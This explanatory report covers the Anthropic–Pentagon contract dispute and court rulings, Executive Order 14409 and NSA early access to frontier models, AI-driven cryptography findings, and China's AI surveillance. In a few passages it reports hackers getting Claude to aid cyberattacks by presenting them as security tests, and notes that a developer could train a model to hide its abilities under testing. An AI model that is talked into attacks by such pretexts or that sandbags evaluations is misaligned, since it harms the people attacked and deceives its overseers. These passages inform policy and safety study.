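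OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but added some limits. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the Windows on Theory post, says the agreement bars the military from using OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including analyzing commercially available data about Americans. The contract also bars using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI will not work with the NSA or the DIA for now, and its leaders have promised to announce any change publicly. But the agreement does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it does not apply to domestic agencies such as the FBI.

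As written, this is close to what Anthropic had asked for. Barak thinks people paid too much attention to the wording and that the safeguards OpenAI builds will be the real test. The contract lets OpenAI run its own safety systems and send its own engineers to work alongside the military. He writes that no safety system is perfect, but that stopping *mass* surveillance does not require a perfect one. He seems to mean that surveillance on that scale takes so many requests that even an imperfect filter would catch some of them. He also wants AI companies to test for this danger as they do for help with biological weapons. He admitted it was too soon to declare victory and called the possible blacklisting of Anthropic "terrible".

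Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, was much harsher. In a message to his staff that later leaked, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies".

In early March OpenAI added language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Other critics objected to the word "intentional". The government describes the NSA's collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental, so a ban on intentional surveillance might not cover it.

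Barak's point about scale is good when an office wants to profile millions of people, but much weaker when an official is after one person, since that might take only a few requests that look like ordinary research. Outsiders also have little way to check, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract and, as Barak notes, secrecy makes abuse in classified work much harder to detect.

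### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

In a case like this, a company has to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for what the government did. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin relied mostly on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon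 gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no security concern about the company.

Lin also found little substance in the security argument. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. During the lawsuit the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could try that, and that nobody had given a reason to suspect Anthropic. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly refusing a contract term is neither sabotage nor subversion.

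Officials had also kept dealing with Anthropic in ways that did not fit the label. They had sent the "very close" email and were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model. Government lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

However, the ruling did not protect the two restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier, and she objected only to the punishment it had added.

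### The appeals court ruling

A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

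On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling depends largely on the definition of a supply chain risk, which is broader in the 2018 law. That definition includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the person need not be an adversary or have a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

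Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for. In 2025, for example, it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given this incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Anthropic also argued that it cannot reach a model after delivery. Katsas replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions, since it cannot use systems "trapped in amber", and that the company decides how to train each one.

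That seems right as a description of the technology. A model's maker keeps some control over it after the customer installs it, at least for as long as the customer wants upgrades. Calling this control a security risk whenever the maker uses it openly is a further claim, and Judge Karen Henderson objected to it in her dissent. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to give in to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

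The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin reasoned that the restrictions had been in place for years without trouble, so the publicity must have provoked the punishment. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had rewarded it with a large contract. He concluded that the refusal to sign must have been the cause.

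Both arguments are weaker than they look, because the Pentagon began to insist on new terms in early 2026 at the same time as the quarrel became public. Anthropic's refusal of those terms seems enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since any customer might drop a supplier that rejects an essential term. The refusal does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude, or why a boot maker should have to. Lin's explanation is more convincing for those measures.

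### Since the appeals ruling

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

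For now Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the loss matters more to military contractors. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law she ruled on, so her ruling can stand, but it doesn't help Anthropic sell to the Pentagon.

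### Whether companies should set limits on a government

Hegseth's insults aside, the Pentagon's case is that voters can remove a president, Congress can stop paying for a program, and courts can halt an illegal one, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If Anthropic can forbid mass surveillance, another company can forbid other uses. For example, a supplier that earned a lot of money in China might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company whose politics they dislike had the same power.

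Anthropic replies that it never tried to decide what the military does. It declined to sell its product for two purposes and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Companies in other fields also refuse to sell for certain uses. Pfizer, for instance, does not allow prisons to use its drugs in executions, so states that want to execute people have to find other drugs or methods. Democratic control was also weaker here than the Pentagon's argument suggests, because Congress never voted to let the military use AI to analyze purchased data on Americans and had only not passed a law against it.

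I think which argument is better depends on how many suppliers there are. If several companies sell equally good models, one company's refusal barely hinders the government, so it makes no sense to call it a veto. But the official who spoke to Axios admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The further ahead a company is, the more its terms of service resemble public policy. A company with the only superintelligence could decide by contract what an army may do. But a government that could force such a company to drop its terms would have removed one of the few outside checks on the government's use of the system.

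The two sides are closer in principle than their language suggests, because both positions leave the decision to Congress. The Pentagon says the law should set the limits, and Amodei says the law is out of date.

### How well a contract can restrain a government

Anthropic's restrictions held for about two years, while the Pentagon was content with them. When the Pentagon wanted to do more than they allowed, it found another supplier within days. A company's contract restricts a government only while the government is willing to keep buying on those terms.

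A contractual ban on surveillance is also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to obey the ban. Americans whose data the Pentagon analyzed in breach of the contract would probably never find out, and could hardly sue over an agreement between two other parties.

A company can get around the enforcement problem by training its model to refuse forbidden requests or by running a filter that blocks them. But the appeals court treated this sort of influence as a possible security risk. If its ruling stands, a supplier has to choose between limits it cannot enforce and limits that may get it blacklisted. OpenAI's safety systems are less likely to get it blacklisted for now because the Pentagon agreed to them, but a future secretary might reject them.

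Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's injunction prevented most of that loss, but a smaller company might have gone out of business before it could get an injunction.

Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. Barak notes that the company's earlier contract had attracted little attention, and that the dispute gave the industry a chance to take AI surveillance as seriously as other major risks. OpenAI's terms now explicitly mention purchased data. But no supplier's terms would bind a government that used an open-weight model, whereas a law requiring a warrant for purchased data would apply whichever model the government used.

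## The NSA's early access to the strongest AI models

Since June 2026, the NSA has had a formal role in deciding which unreleased AI models the government should see early. Some people find this reassuring because a model that can hack needs expert testers. Others fear that a spy agency will get powerful tools before anyone else and then try to justify keeping them to itself.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

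President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. A hacker who learns of such a flaw before the software's maker does can use it to break into computers that run the software.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about protecting computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

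The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. For example, a company that planned to release a model to banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1 could give the government access on September 1. The NSA might then have the model two months before the public.

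An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony, because he thought it might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

Companies can refuse access but have no say over the label, a point Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* attributes to Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. The agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

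### What the order leaves out

The order protects the developers' secrets by making the government's access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. It has no protection for people whose data an agency might analyze with the model, and never mentions privacy. It does not require the agencies to tell Congress or the public how many models they have examined. It also gives no court or outside body the job of reviewing the agencies' decisions, and a company that disagrees with the NSA's label cannot appeal it.

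Some of these omissions are normal. Executive orders are usually brief, and existing laws still apply, though they barely limit what an agency may use AI to infer.

The most important gap is what the agency may do with a model during those 30 days. It could be limited to safety tests, such as checking whether the model can break into a copy of a power company's network, or it could also be allowed to use the model for spying, such as breaking into a foreign ministry's network. The order leaves this question to the framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August but did not publish.

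The administration wants its agencies to use these models as well as test them. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### How a voluntary program came to look like licensing

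The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing system for AI, in which a company would need the government's permission to sell its product. But within two weeks, the government began to act as though it had one.

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

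Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote it and leads the think tank's technology policy work, thinks OpenAI did not need an order because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. By October, his article on the unpublished framework, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), had used the term in the legal publication Lawfare.

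A company has other reasons to cooperate. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the Substack newsletter hightechir, points out that the benchmark is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Early access for trusted partners is also commercially valuable, and the government helps to pick those partners. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the newest model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to rule out.

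Until December, the case for calling this licensing rested on evidence from two companies over one summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, then reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. He did not name the models or his sources. If he is right, developers already need permission in practice to release at least some models.

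Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president acting alone and in secret. He wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

### How the NSA has used Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos before the order. In April, two people told Axios that the agency had the model even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) does not establish how the agency was using it. Most other organizations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

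At first, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cyber defender, was not among the more than 40 organizations to which Anthropic had given Mythos, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA helps American hospitals and city governments keep hackers out, yet it lacked a model that the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, already had. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and the agency may have been slow to ask for access because the administration had been cutting its capacity.

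In early June, reports appeared that the NSA was also using Mythos for cyberattacks. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the model's role as planning, which could involve much less than taking part in a break-in. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed either use. Through the engineers, Anthropic may learn more about how the NSA uses its model than it knew about the Pentagon's use, but people who work on classified projects can rarely tell the public what they see.

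The NSA's own testers used Mythos to attack the agency's internal networks in an authorized exercise, a US official told The Economist's defense editor. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, which many people online took to mean that the model had hacked the NSA on its own. The official said Warner had misunderstood. A model that helps testers get into classified American networks would presumably also help the NSA get into foreign ones.

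The June export controls were meant to keep a powerful model, Mythos 5, away from foreigners, but parts of the NSA lost access too. Some analysts learned that they would no longer have the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who corrected Warner's story said that the NSA's testers had also lost access, because they had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for cyber defenders.

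### The code-breaking discoveries of late 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied together. A large enough quantum computer could find those primes quickly, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved "post-quantum" standards based on other problems. AI poses a different threat because it might discover a faster method that works on ordinary computers.

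Anthropic published its first results on this in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was still choosing its new standards and could reject weak candidates.

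VandeHei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, later told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center privately that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials worried that China might steal the work.

The public heard about this in a confusing week. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to those same standards. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum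 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods, was affected. The price of Bitcoin also fell sharply.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had just published. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in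 *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for a week of increasingly dire speculation.

The statement does not mention a pause, but newspapers had already reported that the NSA asked for one. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times account, in which the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and then confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). All of these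 accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources.

Reuters also described rules the NSA was considering. People doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI would need security clearances, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA would also see significant findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

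### An agency that both makes and breaks codes

The NSA reads foreign communications and protects American systems, and these jobs conflict whenever somebody finds a security flaw. Keeping the flaw secret helps the agency spy, but American systems are easier to protect if everyone learns of the flaw and fixes it. Foreign governments and American banks often use the same encryption, so the agency usually can't weaken it for those governments without also exposing the banks.

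The NSA has sometimes strengthened security and sometimes weakened it or left flaws unfixed. In the 1970s it helped strengthen DES, the government's standard cipher, against an attack that academics had not yet discovered, but it also pushed for a shorter key that made DES easier to break by brute force. In 2013, cryptographers concluded from Snowden's leaks that the NSA had put a back door into a standard method for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method. The agency also kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. After someone stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, other hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

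In December 2026 the NSA mostly acted to protect communications. It urged operators to abandon vulnerable encryption, even though foreign governments that follow this advice will be harder to spy on. According to VandeHei, it also issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

But the change will take many organizations years, and messages that someone has already copied will stay vulnerable even afterward. The NSA itself has warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and it presumably does the same to them. If it knows the details of a weakness before the public does, it can decide which old messages to attack first. A right to see every new finding first would give it that choice each time, and outsiders could not tell whether a delay in disclosure was protecting the public or an operation.

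The companies' stated reason for continuing the research is that codes "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". According to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), independent experts agree with the industry that controls would harm national security. A clearance requirement would also shut out most foreign academics, many of whom helped design and test the standards that Americans are now adopting.

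### From early access to exclusive access

Having a new model to itself for 30 days can benefit the NSA for years. Suppose the model finds a flaw in a common type of router on its first day with the government. The NSA could use the flaw to get into thousands of foreign routers and install hidden software that stays there after the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

The larger fear is that the 30-day period will never end. Officials can always ask for more time, and the better a model is at hacking, the stronger their case will be. The order has no rule about what happens to the government's copy of a model, or its access to one, if the company never releases it. If officials judged a model too dangerous to release, the NSA might go on using it without the public knowing it existed. People who fear an AI-enabled coup see such exclusive access as one step towards it.

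Under the proposed cryptography rules, customers would get a model that could not look for weaknesses in encryption, a few cleared researchers would keep one that could, and the NSA would see their results first. The companies have said they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. There is good reason for these safeguards, since a criminal could do enormous damage with a model without them. But ordinary cryptographers will be less able to check the government's claims about which codes are safe.

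Recent changes in Washington have not added an outside check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), these include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but they apply to the companies, not to the agencies that use their models. Trump called the pact "morally binding", so a company that breaks it mainly risks angering the president.

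Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on December 5 he reminded the companies that they had promised in the Accord to act responsibly, and called their cooperation with the government "essential". VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly helped Clayton get the job. Choosing him makes sense if the main problem is secret testing. It also means that the official who coordinates policy on powerful AI oversees the NSA and other agencies that want to use it.

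### The case for letting the NSA test models

Someone needs to test what these models can do before criminals and foreign governments get them, and some of the tests require security clearances. To check whether a model can break into classified military networks, testers need access to those networks. Publishing the test would help attackers, and a developer could train its model to hide its abilities when tested. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skill and staff to do this work and to handle an encryption emergency. He calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". The Commerce Department's center also tests models, but it is not a code-breaking agency.

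The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which companies and agencies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If these programs work, early access will shorten the time anyone, including the NSA, has to exploit a flaw.

So far the NSA's access has not been exclusive. Anthropic eventually gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. A company earns little from a model it cannot sell, so developers have a strong reason to resist long delays to a release. Chinese developers are only months behind, which limits how long the NSA could be the only one with a particular ability. Both limits would weaken if one project pulled far ahead, or if the government paid a company enough to keep its best model off the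 market.

The program's voluntary status protects companies less than it seems to, given what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order. But the law has not changed, so a company that refuses to take part can still go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, and a judge would see that the order claims no power to require a license. The Congressional Research Service worries about the opposite problem, that developers of dangerous models could decline to take part.

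The loss of Mythos 5 in June is the best evidence that the NSA is not in charge. The agency depended on a private company's servers and permission, and on a White House that cut off the company without protecting NSA analysts' work. To seize control of AI, the NSA would first have to end its dependence on both. This is less reassuring to people who mainly fear the president, because the same episode showed how quickly the executive branch could take a model away from everyone else.

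## China: AI in the surveillance state and the fear of a Chinese lead

The Chinese government already uses AI to watch and censor its citizens, and people who fear a Chinese superintelligence see this as evidence of how the government might use such a system. Some American technologists think that far better AI could make Communist Party rule permanent, and conclude that democracies must build superintelligence first.

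### How a computer system picked people for detention

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. After Uyghurs killed dozens of civilians in a series of attacks that began in 2013, the government restricted religious practice. By 2017 it was sending people for political indoctrination in camps that it calls vocational training centers. The camps may have held up to a million people. Police found many of the detainees through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database and alert system that a state-owned military contractor built.

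Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the platform works. The group obtained a copy of the phone app that police used with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

The platform collects data on everyone in the region, not just suspects. Cameras and checkpoints record people's movements, and other sensors identify nearby phones and computers. The platform also draws on records of electricity use and package deliveries. Officials visit people's homes and enter other details by hand, such as each person's height, blood type and religious practice.

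The platform then looked for anything unusual. People could attract attention by using more electricity than normal, staying abroad too long or often avoiding their own front door. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the platform flagged somebody, an officer was sent to question them and sometimes search their phone. The officer then recorded on a form whether the person seemed suspicious.

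Little of this required advanced AI. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as a rule that police should investigate anyone driving a car registered to somebody else.

Leaked government bulletins show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, according to the journalists' network ICIJ. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that they put 2,096 more under surveillance. Officials could not find some of the others, and some turned out to be dead, with somebody else using their ID cards.

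The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that the centers had ended terrorism in the region. But few of the detainees seem to have been dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyzes a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials had detained, apparently after the platform flagged them. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about 10% of cases, and did not accuse even these people of violence. They detained one woman because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Others had repeatedly switched off their phones, and one man had studied the Quran in the 1980s. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, neither prosecutors nor courts took part in these decisions.

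The software was only part of the reason so many people ended up in camps. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local governments had arrest quotas. To meet them, the source said, officials picked up drunks and people who argued with their neighbors, and accused them of extremism.

### AI in Chinese censorship, policing and courts

All of this happened before today's language models existed. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined what China has done with newer AI since 2023. They work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and used purchasing documents, job advertisements and their own tests of Chinese models.

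AI now does much of the censoring on the Chinese internet and can delete banned material within seconds. People still have to review satire, coded jokes and posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The government makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent and Baidu, two of the country's largest technology companies, sell theirs to smaller firms.

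Chatbots in China must pass political tests before they reach the public. Chinese rules forbid output that incites "subversion of state power" or harms the national image. Under a 2025 standard, developers must discard any source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or "undesirable". They must also test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

Police forces have begun to connect language models to their surveillance systems. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system recognized a fugitive in the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The city added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to the system in 2025. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage.

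In Shanghai, AI also helps supervise officials. Prosecutors there use a model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient, for instance by asking for probation when the model recommends prison, has to explain why on a form that goes to a senior official. An older Shanghai system advises on arrests and bail, using more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job and credit history. Defense lawyers learn what it recommended but not how it works. China's top court says AI will never decide cases, but overworked officials will often accept a recommendation if rejecting it means more paperwork.

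Much of this evidence comes from official announcements and company advertising, which may exaggerate what the software can do. Prosecutors also had little need for AI to win convictions, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI is worsening the justice system's existing abuses rather than creating new kinds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found on their own systems

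AI companies sometimes catch people who work for the Chinese state using American models. The news site Parameter summarized an earlier OpenAI report on China-linked users who wanted to design tools to monitor social media for government clients.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

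Other reports the user pasted in described "cyber special operations" against the Party's critics at home and abroad. These involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. In one operation, the operators spread a fake obituary for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive, with pictures of his supposed gravestone. In another, they claimed to have provoked a critic named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies.

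The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found from it had four views. The harassment of Hui may have worked better, since X had restricted Hui's account by the time OpenAI's investigators looked at it, although they could not confirm why.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that the company had banned two more groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. Their operators also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. The company traced one post that used an AI-edited picture of a data center. OpenAI, which builds data centers and says it develops "democratic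 AI", has an interest in how people read such findings. A few fake accounts do not show that American opposition to data centers comes from China.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious operation. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests.

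Companies can ban such users, but the Takaichi campaign suggests that this only makes them switch to Chinese models.

### Facial recognition and protest

It is harder to establish whether surveillance technology helps a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this for facial recognition by matching news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. The data predate the spread of language models.

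Local police bought more facial recognition after quarters with unusually high unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places that had a lot of it with places that had little would have been misleading. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain, which police can't control, affect whether a local protest happens too. Weather that usually went with unrest led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference.

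Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer people, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs. Two years after a supplier's first contract with police in an area that had just seen unrest, the company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses.

Beraja and colleagues measured reported incidents rather than discontent, and people who stay home because of the cameras may be as angry as before. The researchers also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The fall in police hiring may matter more in the long run because it suggests that a government with better technology needs fewer people to keep order.

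### Why AI might make a dictatorship last longer

A dictator needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will tell him the truth, and he can't count on either. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party found other commanders, but it might have fallen if enough of them had also refused. During the Great Leap Forward, thirty years earlier, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state then took grain from villages that were already starving, and tens of millions of people died.

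The official in Xinjiang described similar problems on a small scale. The platform sent out so many alerts that officials stopped investigating them properly. If it had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields and, when he said yes, report that everything was fine. The app scored officials on their work, but this evidently did not make them careful. "Everyone wants to leave," the official told Human Rights Watch. It was unclear whether officials had stopped trying out of conscience or exhaustion. Neither would affect an AI investigator, which could question the villager itself and check his answer against his phone's location.

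Von Knebel (2026) makes a historical version of this argument in *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. He argues that rulers often shared power because they needed something from ordinary people. Most European countries that gave everyone the vote did so around major wars, when they needed large armies. Factory owners needed educated workers. If machines can do the fighting and the work, rulers lose these reasons to share power. Automated armed forces could also make coups less likely, and AI advisers could help autocrats use information more effectively, something democracies have usually done better. Scholars dispute much of the history he relies on, and his conclusions apply to machines far more capable than today's.

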